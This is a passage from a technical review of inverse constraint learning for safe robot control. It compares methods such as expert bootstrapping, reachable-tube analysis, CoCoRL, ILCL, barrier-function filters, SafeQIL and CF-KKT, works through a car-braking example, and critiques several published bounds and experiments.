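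Resets require a simulator that can start in any state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

### Putting demonstrations in the replay buffer

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (Wu and Choudhury, 2024) uses the demonstrations without resets. Algorithms like SAC store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Wu and Choudhury add the expert's transitions to each sample, so the learner sees high-reward states before it can reach them by itself.

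They also use the expert's next action to estimate the value of the state it leads from. The usual estimate relies on the learner's own action, which may be poor early in training. If Q_E and Q_L are the estimated values of the expert's and the learner's actions, the new estimate is

α · log(exp(Q_E/α) + exp(Q_L/α)),

where α is now the weight of the entropy bonus. This is close to the larger of the two values and exceeds it by at most 0.69α. A bad expert action therefore does little harm, as long as the critic recognises that it is bad.

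The table shows how much faster the method reached 70% of the expert's performance than a standard IRL baseline:

| Simulated robot | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2.13 times |
| Ant | 2.6 times |
| Walker | 3.36 times |
| Hopper | 18 times |

The learner does more than copy the expert. In a small tree environment where 20% of the learner's actions were random, a learner with expert transitions in its buffer could recover after leaving the expert's path, while a cloned policy could not.

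These experiments learned a reward, not a constraint, so the speed-ups may differ for ICL. The method fits the folded game well because Hugessen and colleagues already use SAC and recompute the learned cost of each stored transition when they sample it. This lets the learner keep its experience from earlier rounds as the constraint changes. In a multi-task game, the learner could also use demonstrations from the other tasks, since the dynamics are the same and every task's reward is known. Kim and colleagues' implementation uses PPO, which has no replay buffer, so its users would have to change the solver first.

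### When matching the expert is not enough

The guarantees for expert resets compare the learner with the expert, not with the best possible policy. Swamy and colleagues note that such methods have guarantees only relative to policies that visit states similar to the expert's. This is enough for the single-task guarantee, which only requires the learner to match the expert's reward.

But if the expert is safe yet careless, a user may want a learner that finds a better safe policy. As in the tree example, the constraint player learns about a forbidden shortcut only if the learner finds it.

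Expert resets make some shortcuts easier to find. With four actions, a shortcut that branches off five steps before the end is one of 1,024 possible endings, so a learner that starts there can try them all. A shortcut that leaves the expert's path at the first step and needs 20 exact moves is as hard to find as before. The expert transitions in the buffer do not contain that route either.

A user can save computation by using expert data in most rounds, then running a few longer solves from the usual start under the final constraint. If one of these solves finds a policy that earns much more reward than the expert, someone who knows the safety rule should review it before the robot uses it. The policy may be a better way to do the task, or it may use a forbidden shortcut that the earlier rounds missed.

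## What more tasks cannot reveal: failure itself or the point of no return

A car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, where v is its speed and b is its braking rate, which is 10 metres here. If the car is any closer than that at the same speed, a crash is unavoidable, even though it hasn't touched anything yet. If the brakes are worn and can slow it by only 2.5 m/s², the point of no return is 20 metres from the wall.

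A driver who never hits the wall is also never 8 metres away from it at 10 m/s, because even good brakes could not stop the car in time. The demonstrations therefore fit two rules equally well. One forbids only the *failure set*, the states in which failure has already happened. The other forbids the *backward reachable tube*, which also includes every state from which no action can prevent failure. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ICL recovers the tube, however many tasks the demonstrations cover. This matters when a user applies the learned constraint to another car, because the failure set depends only on where the wall is, while the tube also depends on the brakes.

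### Why safe demonstrations fit both rules

Lemma 4.1 of Qadri and colleagues compares two experts with the same objective. The first must never enter the failure set, and the second must never enter the tube. The lemma states that their optimal policies are the same, and the proof is short:

1. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure.
2. A policy that enters the tube is bound to fail, so a policy that avoids failure also avoids the tube.

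Both experts therefore choose from the same policies. The argument also applies to any rule in between, such as one that forbids the failure set and only part of the rest of the tube.

The lemma requires a budget of 0. With a positive budget, the two rules no longer allow the same policies. Suppose a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, which allows one crash in 100 trips. A car that brakes slightly too late at 10 m/s spends about two seconds in the tube before it hits the wall, or 20 steps in a simulator that runs ten steps per second. If each of those steps costs 1, the same budget allows only about one crash in 2,000 trips.

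Failure also has to happen before the episode ends to be recorded. A recording that ends when the car is 5 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s contains states from the tube but no crash.

Qadri and colleagues define the tube by the worst disturbance that could occur, such as a gust of wind. If a gust could reduce the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the tube at 10 m/s would extend 12.5 metres from the wall. On a calm day, though, a driver could start braking at 11 metres and still stop in time. Demonstrations that include such stops rule out part of the tube, so the lemma also requires that the experts drive as though the worst gust might come.

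### How one round of the game finds the tube

The lemma shows that demonstrations cannot separate the two rules, but not which one an algorithm will return. Theorem 4.2 answers this for a single round of the game with an entropy bonus for both the learner and the expert:

1. The first constraint is zero everywhere, so the learner is free to go anywhere. Its entropy bonus gives every state a positive probability of a visit.
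2. The expert avoids failure, and therefore the tube. Its own entropy bonus makes it visit every state outside the tube.
3. The constraint player fits a classifier that separates the learner's states from the expert's. The best possible one, up to an added constant, is ĉ(s) = log[ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s)], where ρ_L and ρ_E are how often the learner and the expert visit state s.
4. Inside the tube, ρ_E is 0 and the cost is infinite. Everywhere else the cost is finite.

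The states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube. The least-squares fit used by Kim and colleagues identifies the same states, since it assigns the maximum cost of 1 to every state that only the learner visits.

The theorem assumes an exact policy solver, an exact classifier and an expert whose randomness covers every safe state. The last is the hardest to get. In the four-route game, the learner explored but the expert always took route B, so the learned constraint banned the safe routes C and D. The theorem avoids this only because its expert explores too. With real demonstrations, the flagged states are the tube plus any safe states the experts missed.

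Additional tasks can supply the missing coverage. Qadri and colleagues remark that the proof still holds if ρ_E is the sum of all the experts' visits, as long as the tasks share the same states, dynamics and constraint. Each safe state then needs a visit from only one expert. Inside the tube, however, every term of the sum is 0, whatever the experts' rewards. More tasks can therefore shrink the flagged set towards the tube, but cannot remove any of the tube's states from it. This limit is on which states the rule forbids, so it is separate from the shaping terms, which leave the exact size of a cost undetermined.

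Changing the dynamics can provide information that changing the reward can't. For example, a driver with better brakes can be 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and still stop.

### Two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car whose state is its position and heading. The true constraint was a round obstacle of radius 1, and each task had its own start and goal. The learned constraint was a small neural network that took the full state as input.

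They built an agile car and a less agile one. Both have a nominal forward speed of 0.6, which the driver can change by up to 1.5 in the agile car and 0.7 in the other, so the agile car can reverse at 0.9 and the less agile one at only 0.1. Their maximum turning rates are 1.5 and 0.7. A disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. If it pushes the car straight towards the obstacle along one axis, the agile car can back away faster than it is pushed, but the other has to turn away in time, so its tube is larger.

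The researchers computed the true tubes using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. It first sets each state's value to the distance from the obstacle. Then, working backwards in time, it lowers the value wherever the worst disturbance could force the car closer later, even with the best driving. States with a negative final value form the tube. For the car and the wall, the value is the distance minus v²/(2b). At 15 metres and 10 m/s, it is 5 with good brakes and −5 with worn ones. For the simulated cars, the calculation used a grid of 8 million states and required knowing where the obstacle was.

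ICL used only the demonstrations, the rewards and the simulator. After five rounds with about 200 tasks, Qadri and colleagues flagged every state with a learned cost above 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. For both cars, the flagged regions looked similar to the computed tubes, apart from errors that they attribute to gaps in the demonstrations.

Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over three random seeds, appear only in a chart that doesn't state the values. According to the caption, the scores compare the learned constraint with the true failure set, but they are cited in the text as evidence that the constraint approximates the tube. These are different tests for the less agile car, because its tube includes states where the car hasn't hit anything yet. A perfect copy of that tube would therefore have less than perfect precision against the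 failure set.

The scores could also have a simpler explanation. Drivers of a clumsy car may keep further away from the obstacle, which would also enlarge the flagged region. If the flagged region is the tube, it should depend on heading, because at the same position close to the obstacle, a car facing it may be unable to avoid a collision while one facing away is safe. Scores broken down by heading would test this directly. For now, the mathematical argument is stronger evidence than the experiment, which covers one type of car and one obstacle.

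### Moving the constraint to another car

A constraint learned from one car may end up in another. Qadri and colleagues consider three cases, assuming that the learned constraint is exactly the first car's tube and that the new car can obey it. The table applies them to cars approaching the wall at 10 m/s:

| Demonstrating car's braking | New car's braking | Distance required by learned rule | New car's stopping distance | Their conclusion | Result for the braking car |
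|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost instant | 5 m/s² | Almost 0 m | 10 m | No loss | No loss |
| 2.5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 20 m | 10 m | Over-cautious | Over-cautious |
| 5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 10 m | 20 m | Over-cautious | No loss |

In the first row, the demonstrating car can stop so quickly that its tube is nearly identical to the failure set. By the lemma, a planner for the new car finds the same policies whether its constraint is this tube or the new car's own.

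In the second row, the learned rule makes the new car perform worse than it could. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and should stop just in front of it as soon as possible. With its own brakes, it could drive on for 3 seconds and brake for 2. Under the learned rule, it must start braking after 2 seconds and brake gently for 4, so it arrives a second later. The rule can also make a task impossible. If the car starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it already breaks the rule, although it could easily stop before the wall.

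In the third row, Qadri and colleagues conclude that the new car would again avoid states from which it could stay safe. This doesn't follow from their own assumptions. A policy that keeps the new, less agile car safe has to stay outside that car's tube, and so also outside the learned tube, which lies within it. Conversely, any policy that satisfies the constraint avoids failure, because the learned tube contains the failure set. The constraint therefore allows exactly the safe policies. Qadri and colleagues argue that the states the new car must avoid under the learned constraint form a superset of its own tube. That is correct, but the two sets are equal here.

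The braking car example confirms this. With worn brakes, a car moving at 10 m/s has to start braking 20 metres from the wall. As it slows, its distance from the wall is always twice what the learned rule requires, so it never breaks the rule. If it starts braking at 15 metres, it breaks the learned rule 5 metres from the wall, at about 7 m/s, and hits the wall at 5 m/s. Both rules reject this policy, and neither rejects a safe one.

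In general, a transferred constraint does not reduce reward if it contains the failure set and lies within the new system's own tube. "Less agile" must therefore mean less capable in every respect. If the new car brakes worse but steers better, its tube may not contain the old one, and the constraint may forbid states from which the new car could swerve to safety. False alarms in the learned constraint can also reduce reward in all three cases.

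All of this assumes a planner that looks ahead using the new car's dynamics. Some systems instead use the constraint as a trigger, letting the car drive freely until it is about to break the rule. In the third case, the trigger would apply the brakes 10 metres from the wall, and the car with worn brakes would hit it at about 7 m/s. The same danger applies to the barrier functions that Yang and Sibai build from a learned constraint, because these rely on the system being able to stay outside the flagged states.

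Learning the tube can be an advantage if the car stays the same. Qadri and colleagues argue that it should reduce the number of samples a policy search needs. The lemma suggests a reason. Both rules allow the same policies, but the tube reveals a mistake as soon as it becomes irreversible, while the failure set reveals it only at the crash. A trigger for the original car also needs the tube. A user who plans to change cars would rather have the failure set, because a reachability solver can use it to compute a new tube for each car.

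### Intersecting constraints from different dynamics

Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and taking the minimum of the learned costs. A state is then forbidden only if every learned constraint forbids it. The tubes all contain the failure set, so their intersection does too.

The proposal has limited benefit for the braking cars because their tubes are nested, and the intersection of nested tubes is the tube of the most agile system. The tube for 5 m/s² lies inside the one for 2.5 m/s², so the intersection is the 5 m/s² tube, and adding cars with worse brakes would not change it. Adding a car that brakes at 50 m/s² would reduce the forbidden distance at 10 m/s to 1 metre.

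Systems with different strengths are more useful. Suppose one car brakes well but steers badly, and another does the opposite. In some states in front of a tree, only the first car can avoid it, and in others only the second can. The intersection removes these states and keeps those in which neither car could avoid the tree. This remaining set may still be larger than the tree itself.

Even so, the intersection contains the failure set and lies within the tube of every car that contributed to it, so by the condition above it allows each of these cars exactly its safe policies. The users can therefore share one constraint among these cars without recovering the failure set exactly.

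However, the minimum drops a ban if even one learner misses it. If one learner never drove into part of the obstacle, its constraint may give that part a cost of 0, and the intersection then allows it. Separate training on the four-route tasks had the same weakness when the learner did not explore.

### Learning from features the dynamics do not change

Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics, provided the new system can match the expert's behaviour in terms of those features. For the car, such a feature could be the distance to the wall, without the speed.

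Suppose one expert drives past a wall at 10 m/s and another parks half a metre from it. A constraint that depends only on distance must allow half a metre, because the second expert parked there. It also can't forbid being 8 metres away at 10 m/s without forbidding the same distance at walking pace. If the demonstrations include every distance down to half a metre, the constraint can forbid only shorter distances, which are almost the same as the failure set, however well the experts' cars could brake.

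So tasks that differ only in reward can help if the class of constraints is too simple to represent the tube. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows the cost to be any function of the full state. Kim and colleagues used a constraint that depended only on position, which probably helps explain why they recovered the walls of the ant maze so cleanly.

The grid method of Chou and colleagues can also use such features. If safe demonstrations have shown that every position outside the wall is safe, then a faster trajectory that goes through the wall and obeys the car's dynamics must violate the constraint at a position inside the wall.

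Choosing the features requires some knowledge of the rule. The University of Waterloo thesis *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* instead applies a statistical test to the data to select the inputs a constraint depends on, and evaluates this method in synthetic, robotic and driving environments. But the tube depends on speed, so a test that works well could keep speed as an input. A user who wants the failure set would have to leave speed out deliberately.

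Some everyday rules also look more like a tube than a failure set. In a merging example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, cars need larger gaps at high speed in bad weather. The failure is a collision, and the gap leaves enough room to prevent one. A constraint learned from gaps on dry roads could therefore be too lenient if used as a trigger in the rain. If the gap is the only feature, the learner can't represent the difference between dry and wet roads.

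### Later approaches

Researchers have since worked on transfer and on separating constraints from dynamics, mostly with methods other than the intersection. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints as logical formulas that can describe the order of events. In new environments, policies trained under the learned formulas had an average violation rate of 7.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, and an average reward of 0.86 on a scale where values above 1 suggest that the agent is ignoring constraints. *ILCL* also learned a stable-contact rule in simulation and applied it to a real robot that puts a peg into a shallow hole. These results are encouraging for constraints built from higher-level features, but the real-world test was qualitative, and the averages do not isolate the effect of changed dynamics.

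Yue and colleagues study when a transferred constraint gives a nearly optimal policy in a new environment. Their work complements the three cases above, which assume that the learner has recovered the tube exactly and that the budget is 0.

If the form of the constraint is known, Zhang and colleagues use their learned dynamics model to look for constraint parameters under which each demonstration satisfies the conditions for a locally optimal trajectory. These conditions include multipliers for the dynamics as well as for the constraint. For the car, the dynamics multipliers carry the effect of the wall backwards in time, so the method can account for the driver braking 10 metres from the wall without a rule against being there.

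This makes the failure set a possible explanation, but by Lemma 4.1 the tube remains one too. Ruling out the tube takes something else, such as restricting the constraint to depend only on position. An accurate dynamics model also matters, and the researchers analyse how model errors affect the recovered parameters.

When the form of the constraint is unknown, Zhang and colleagues use a neural network and check each transition separately, because conditions that link whole trajectories are inconvenient for training on small random batches. Checking transitions separately loses the exact link between the braking and the later encounter with the wall, but a network that takes speed as an input could still learn to forbid both the approach and the crash.

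## Choosing another formulation when an assumption of the game fails

The constraint game needs a known reward for every task, a single constraint that all tasks share and that can be written as a cost on individual states and actions, and a simulator in which the learner may violate the constraint during training. Real projects often lack one of these. Other methods work without it, but they usually lack something else that the game provides.

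### Unknown rewards: staying within what the experts did

A car maker may have many recordings of careful drivers without knowing what each driver wanted from the trip. Lindner and colleagues designed convex constraint learning for reinforcement learning (CoCoRL) for this case. The method describes each expert by *feature expectations*, the expected discounted totals over an episode of d chosen features, such as time spent speeding or too close to another car. It assumes that every true cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. There may be several costs, each with its own unknown budget.

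By the safety theorem, a policy is safe if its feature expectations are a weighted average of the experts'. Costs are linear in the features, so the policy's cost is the same weighted average of the experts' costs. Each expert's cost is within the budget, so the average is too. The experts must be safe but need not be optimal.

Together, these averages form the convex hull of the experts' feature expectations, a solid with flat faces. Each face is a linear inequality on the features, which is equivalent to a cost with a budget. CoCoRL therefore passes these inequalities to an ordinary CRL solver as constraints and solves the new task once.

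In the four-route example, the features are the routes, and the experts take B, C and D. CoCoRL allows every mixture of these three routes and never A, so it finds the right rule without using any of the rewards.

### Is the safe set too small?

Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to replaying expert behaviour cannot generalise meaningfully and may do very badly on a new task. But Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can certify a larger safe set from the same information, because the true constraints might be exactly the hull's faces, in which case every demonstration would be safe but any policy outside the hull would be unsafe.

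Both claims are correct, as the example of the four routes shows. After seeing only tasks 1 and 2, CoCoRL allows B and C, while MT-ICL bans only A. On task 3, CoCoRL therefore takes B, worth 0.5, and MT-ICL takes D, worth 1.0. But a rule that forbids both A and D fits the two demonstrations equally well, even for a learner who knows the rewards. If that is the true rule, MT-ICL breaks it. The choice between the two methods depends on whether a violation or a lost reward would be worse.

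The objection is strongest when the new reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the costs. A linear function on a convex hull is maximized at a corner, and every corner corresponds to an expert, so the learner can do no better than copy the expert who does best on the new task.

Coarser features give the learner more freedom. At the simulated junction described earlier, where the experts only turned left or right, Lindner and colleagues used four features for the constraints: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. The learner could still drive straight on, because the direction of travel was not among the features. But the safety theorem no longer applies if a rule depends on anything outside these features, such as who has right of way.

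The hull can also exclude policies that are obviously safe. Suppose one driver speeds 20% of the time and never gets too close, and another gets too close 20% of the time and never speeds. A driver who does each 10% of the time is inside the hull, but a driver who does neither is outside it, because the data alone cannot exclude a rule that requires some bad driving. A user who knows that every feature is always harmful can safely add any policy that has less of every feature than some policy in the hull.

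### How many demonstrations the hull needs

If the experts are optimal and all rewards are linear in the features, each expert's feature expectations lie at a corner (vertex) of the true safe set. The learner loses nothing on a new task once it has seen the corner that is best for it. Let V be an upper bound on the number of corners. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for new tasks drawn from the same distribution, the probability of any loss is at most δ after

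K ≥ ln(δ/V) / ln(1 − δ/V)

demonstrations. V can be large, since it is typically of order n^(d/2) for n constraints and d features, with d/2 rounded down.

Suppose four limits form a box with 16 corners. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1,843 demonstrations, but a closer analysis using the same proof shows that 118 are enough. If experts show a corner with probability p, the probability that the new task needs this corner and no earlier expert has shown it is p(1 − p)^K, which is at most 1/(eK). Summing over the V corners gives a loss probability of at most V/(eK), which is below 0.05 when K = 118. In the junction experiment, the learner earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations.

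The published bound for approximately optimal experts is of little use. For four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, it requires more than 10¹⁸ demonstrations. Its proof also treats a probability density as a probability. An expert who draws from a continuum of policies has zero probability of choosing one exactly at a corner, so the loss can shrink towards zero but does not reach it.

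All of this assumes exact feature expectations. A user has to estimate them from recordings, and for n constraints, K experts and a permitted excess cost of ε, each expert has to supply at least

ln(nK/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

trajectories. The paper prints d/(1 − γ) in place of 1/(1 − γ)², because its proof leaves out a square in a standard inequality. With four constraints, 200 experts, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5 (5% of the maximum cost), the corrected formula gives 1,936 trajectories per expert. Few drivers will make the same trip that often, so in practice the hull rests on rough estimates.

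### Results and cost of CoCoRL

On the 10-by-10 grids where inferred penalties had proved unsafe, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, and their rewards approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. It also stayed safe when the researchers removed the random moves present during training. A baseline that copied the best expert policy became unsafe in that test because the same actions now led to different places.

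At the junction, the solver sometimes failed to find any policy inside a small hull. The car then defaulted to standing still in front of the junction, which is safe but yields no reward.

One CoCoRL experiment at the junction took about 5 hours, compared with about 20 for the penalty-based baselines, which optimise policies in an inner loop. Lindner and colleagues did not test MT-ICL, but it also has such a loop, so it would probably take longer than CoCoRL. Computing the hull took negligible time. With many features, the number of faces on the hull can grow very rapidly, and Lindner and colleagues suggest using an approximate hull in that case.

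### Unlabelled experts with different preferences

Multi-objective constraint inference (MOCI), from Shah and colleagues, also does without known rewards, but it tries to recover them. It assumes that the experts fall into a few types, such as walkers who like grass and walkers who like rocks, and that nobody has labelled which trajectory came from which type. All types avoid the same forbidden states. Each pass of the method has three steps:

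1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's reward weights to fit the trajectories that probably belong to it.
3. Run the greedy likelihood search on all the demonstrations together to forbid states that no expert visited.

The cost is of order

passes × types × |S||A|T × (1 + gradient steps + states forbidden × candidates tested).

Shah and colleagues treat everything except |S||A|T as constant and conclude that the cost grows with the square of a grid's side length. This estimate is too low because T also grows with the side length, and the numbers of forbidden and candidate states may grow too. Even if only |S| and T grow, doubling the side makes a run take eight times as long. When the side went from 5 to 10, their measured times rose from about 0.3 to 1.6 seconds for short paths and from about 0.4 to 4.7 seconds for long ones.

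On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared error in the constraint was 0.027, against 0.25 for an extension of Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues. Clustering does not seem to be the main reason for MOCI's lower error. In a separate test with 50 random sets of demonstrations, its error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between sets. Banning only unvisited states may have helped more.

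MOCI trains no policies by reinforcement learning, so it needs much less computation than MT-ICL on a small grid. But the user has to know the environment's dynamics and choose the number of types in advance, and MOCI handles only outright bans. It has no safety bound like the game's, and Shah and colleagues did not compare it with MT-ICL.

### Rules about order and time

A cook who has handled raw chicken must wash their hands before touching the salad. A cost on single states can't express this rule if the state records only where the hands are, because touching the salad is sometimes allowed and sometimes not. A user who knows which events matter can add them to the state, for example as a flag for unwashed hands, and run MT-ICL as before. *ILCL* (inverse logic-constraint learning) is for users who don't know which events to track.

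The method keeps the two-player game but replaces the cost function with a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The constraint player is a genetic algorithm that stores formulas as trees, swaps and mutates their branches, and keeps the formulas that score best. A formula's score is the share of the learner's trajectories that break it, or zero if even one expert trajectory breaks it. A penalty on large trees favours simple formulas.

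The policy player then needs a memory, so *ILCL* converts the formula into a small automaton that tracks how much of the rule the robot has fulfilled, and adds the automaton's state to the robot's own. A violation may become clear only at the end of an episode, so the method spreads the violation's cost evenly over all the steps and trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier.

The experiments cover two navigation rules, a wiping task and a task in which a gripper inserts a peg into a shallow hole. One navigation rule requires the robot to visit a red, a green and a blue region in that order. In new environments, MT-ICL broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of episodes on every task, as did nearly all the other baselines. *ILCL* had the lowest violation rate on every task, but its rate on the peg task was still 63.3%.

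The 7.8% average mentioned earlier counts only trajectories that satisfied the learned formula. On the peg task, the violation rate for such trajectories was 11.2% in the example reported, so most of the 63.3% probably comes from the policy solver producing trajectories that violate the formula. The comparison with MT-ICL is good evidence that a cost function without memory cannot represent these rules. It provides little evidence about which method is better for an ordinary ban, because no task tested such a ban by itself. The other navigation rule banned red regions, but it also banned blue ones until the robot had reached a green one.

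*ILCL* cites Kim and colleagues for the convergence of the game, but their bound requires a no-regret constraint player. ILCL's genetic search may miss the best formula, and even choosing the best formula against all past policies is not no-regret in general without a regulariser. Among the formulas from different rounds, ILCL keeps the one whose policy acts most like the expert in the states the expert visited. MT-ICL users could apply the same test.

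*ILCL* keeps the nested loop, so it does not save computation compared with MT-ICL, and its search over formulas adds more. Even when reusing a learned formula, the real robot needed 4 hours of training, within 10,000 steps, for each new tilt of the hole to find a policy that obeyed the formula.

### A filter for an existing controller

Some users already have a controller that does the job and only want to stop it from doing harm. Yang and Sibai turn a learned constraint into a *control barrier function* B, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A filter checks each action the controller proposes and changes it as little as possible so that

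(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. For example, if a robot is in a state with B = 2 and α is 0.5 per second, B may fall by at most 1 per second. The closer B gets to 0, the more slowly it may fall, so a robot that starts with B above 0 never crosses the boundary. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest permitted action is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every time step.

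The training follows MT-ICL, except that the filtered controller replaces constrained reinforcement learning. In each round, the filtered controller produces trajectories, and a regression separates their states from the expert's. The resulting constraint is used to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and a second network learns B from these labels. A shortcut is to train the second network only in the last round. In earlier rounds, the method tries a grid of possible actions and, among those that do not lead to a state labeled unsafe, picks the one closest to the controller's.

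The table shows how often the robots collided and how often they reached the goal. The last two columns are for barrier functions trained on the true safety labels.

| System | Collisions | Goal reached | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0% | 80.6% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
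| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels work about as well as the true ones on the pendulum and the car, but much worse on the quadrotor. Part of that gap comes from the shortcut. Without it, the quadrotor collided in 9.3% of runs and reached the goal in 87.6%, and training took about 25% longer. With two earlier methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations, the quadrotor collided in 66% and 75% of runs.

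The guarantee that the robot never crosses the boundary holds for an exact barrier function, not for a network fitted to samples. A filter also has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so ICL's tendency to recover the backward reachable tube is useful here. Each round takes less computation than in MT-ICL because it doesn't train a policy by reinforcement learning, but the user has to supply the equations of motion and a controller that the expert would have followed if safety were not a concern.

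### Constraints that differ between tasks

MT-ICL gives misleading results if the tasks do not share one rule, for example, when a fifth expert took route A because it was safe on that task.

Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume that tasks are related but distinct. Their method uses earlier tasks to learn a *meta-prior*, a starting guess about typical rewards and constraints, and then adapts it to a new task using only a few demonstrations. In the four-route example, such a learner could start from the guess that A is usually forbidden and drop it for the fifth task. Training involves two nested optimisation problems, with the prior over rewards in the upper level and the prior over constraints in the lower one.

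Liu and Zhu prove that the algorithm reaches an ε-stationary point in O(1/ε²) iterations. At such a point the gradient is so small that small adjustments barely improve the solution, but a much better one may exist elsewhere. The game's bound on the number of rounds has the same form, but its ε is an error in cost per step, so the two bounds are not comparable. Liu and Zhu also bound the error on an arbitrary new task, and in their experiments the priors adapted well from few demonstrations.

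The 1/ε² figure covers only the number of iterations, and each iteration also has to handle the lower-level problem, so training is unlikely to take less computation than MT-ICL. The advantage comes later, when each new task needs few demonstrations. If the tasks share one rule, giving each task its own constraint loses the benefit of pooling their demonstrations.

According to Papadopoulos and Vouros, a method called multi-modal ICRL infers several sets of constraints from a mixture of unlabelled demonstrations by experts who obey different rules.

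### When the nested loop costs too much

Papadopoulos and Vouros avoid the loop by not learning a constraint at all. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains one policy with soft actor-critic, in which a critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a state belongs to the experts' distribution. The algorithm uses this probability in two ways:

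- In familiar states the learner receives the task's reward, and in unfamiliar ones a penalty, the logarithm of the probability. In between, it receives a blend.
- In unfamiliar states, training pushes Q down whenever it exceeds the value of the most similar demonstrated state.

The learner therefore gains little by leaving familiar states for a high reward, but it can still earn reward by returning to them. The published formula selects the demonstrated state with the *smallest* cosine similarity, which would be the least similar state, so anyone implementing the method should check this step.

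A theorem supports the cap on Q, but only if each state is labelled either safe or unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that the inequality may fail for probabilities, which the algorithm uses.

They collected 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The human demonstrators had a cost of 0 on all of them.

| Task | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human | Cost, SafeQIL | Cost, no safety method |
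|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 | 11.4 | 34.2 | 49.2 |
| Circle within a boundary | 27.1 | 24.3 | 29.3 | 392.2 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 | 14.1 | 70.1 | 299.3 |
| Push a box | −0.6 | 7.5 | 57.2 | 245.4 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than plain reinforcement learning on all four tasks. But it never met the constraint game's standard of at least the expert's reward at no more than the expert's cost, and on three tasks it had both a lower reward and a higher cost than the expert. The competing constraint-learning methods, which did not include MT-ICL, also had trouble on these tasks. On the circling task, though, a variational method from the benchmark of Liu, Luo and colleagues had a cost of only 5.5 with almost the same reward as SafeQIL.

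SafeQIL replaces all the rounds of the game with a single reinforcement learning run. But it produces a policy for only one task, without a rule that a planner could apply to others, so each new task needs its own demonstrations and its own run. It also explores the environment during training, which can cause harm.

### When no one may act unsafely, even in training

A company with a single expensive robot may have no simulator and no wish to let the robot find out what breaks it. Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), the method of Zhang and colleagues, learns a constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Its name refers to the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the best solution of a constrained problem has to satisfy. As described earlier, it fits a model of the robot's motion and uses better-paid behaviour in the model as examples of what the rule forbids. The selection works as follows:

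1. Take a short window from a demonstration and add random noise to the expert's actions.
2. Run the original and the altered actions through the learned model from the same starting state.
3. Add up the reward in each window, plus an estimate of what the robot could still earn from its final state.
4. If the altered version has the higher total, train the constraint to give its states a high average cost.

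The estimate in step 3 prevents the common mistake of concluding that rushing is forbidden just because a robot that rushes into a dead end may earn more reward over the next few steps.

By Lemma 1, the inference is exact if the expert is optimal, the model is correct and the estimate equals the most the robot could still earn *safely*. An altered window with a higher total must then break the rule at some step, because otherwise the robot could follow it, continue safely and beat the expert. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice. The optimality condition is also stricter than in MT-ICL, whose guarantee covers any safe expert.

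The main baseline was ICSDICE, a method that learns from a fixed dataset that includes possibly unsafe behaviour. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. On five simulated robots, policies based on CF-KKT's constraints had between 35% and 97% fewer violating time steps than those based on ICSDICE. An ant robot, for example, averaged 2.8 violating steps out of 1,000 instead of 87.5, but earned about 10% less reward.

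The constraint learner in the robot tests used 50,000 expert transitions, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 from other policies. But the final policies seem to have come from the larger mixed dataset, after the learned constraint had filtered out transitions it classified as unsafe. The tests therefore give more support for learning a constraint without unsafe data than for learning a whole policy that way.

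When the user knows the form of the rule, the parameter search described earlier replaces the neural constraint. When the true position limit was −3, the search estimated it from a single demonstration as −2.98 on a half-cheetah robot, but as −2.05 on an ant robot whose demonstrations were further from optimal.

CF-KKT learns the rule without rounds or solving a constrained problem, so it should take much less computation than MT-ICL, although no experiment compares them. It requires a differentiable reward, and the user has to tune the loss weights for each environment. The motion model also has to be accurate slightly beyond the demonstrations, where by design there are no data to check it.

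### The alternatives side by side

The cost column compares each method with MT-ICL. Where no experiment measured the difference, it follows from how the methods work.

| Assumption that fails | Method | Guarantee | Cost compared with MT-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewards are known | CoCoRL | Every policy in the hull is safe, if costs are linear in the features and the averages are exact | Lower: one constrained solve per new task |
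| The rewards are known and the experts labelled | MOCI | None for the recovered rule | Lower on small grids with known dynamics |
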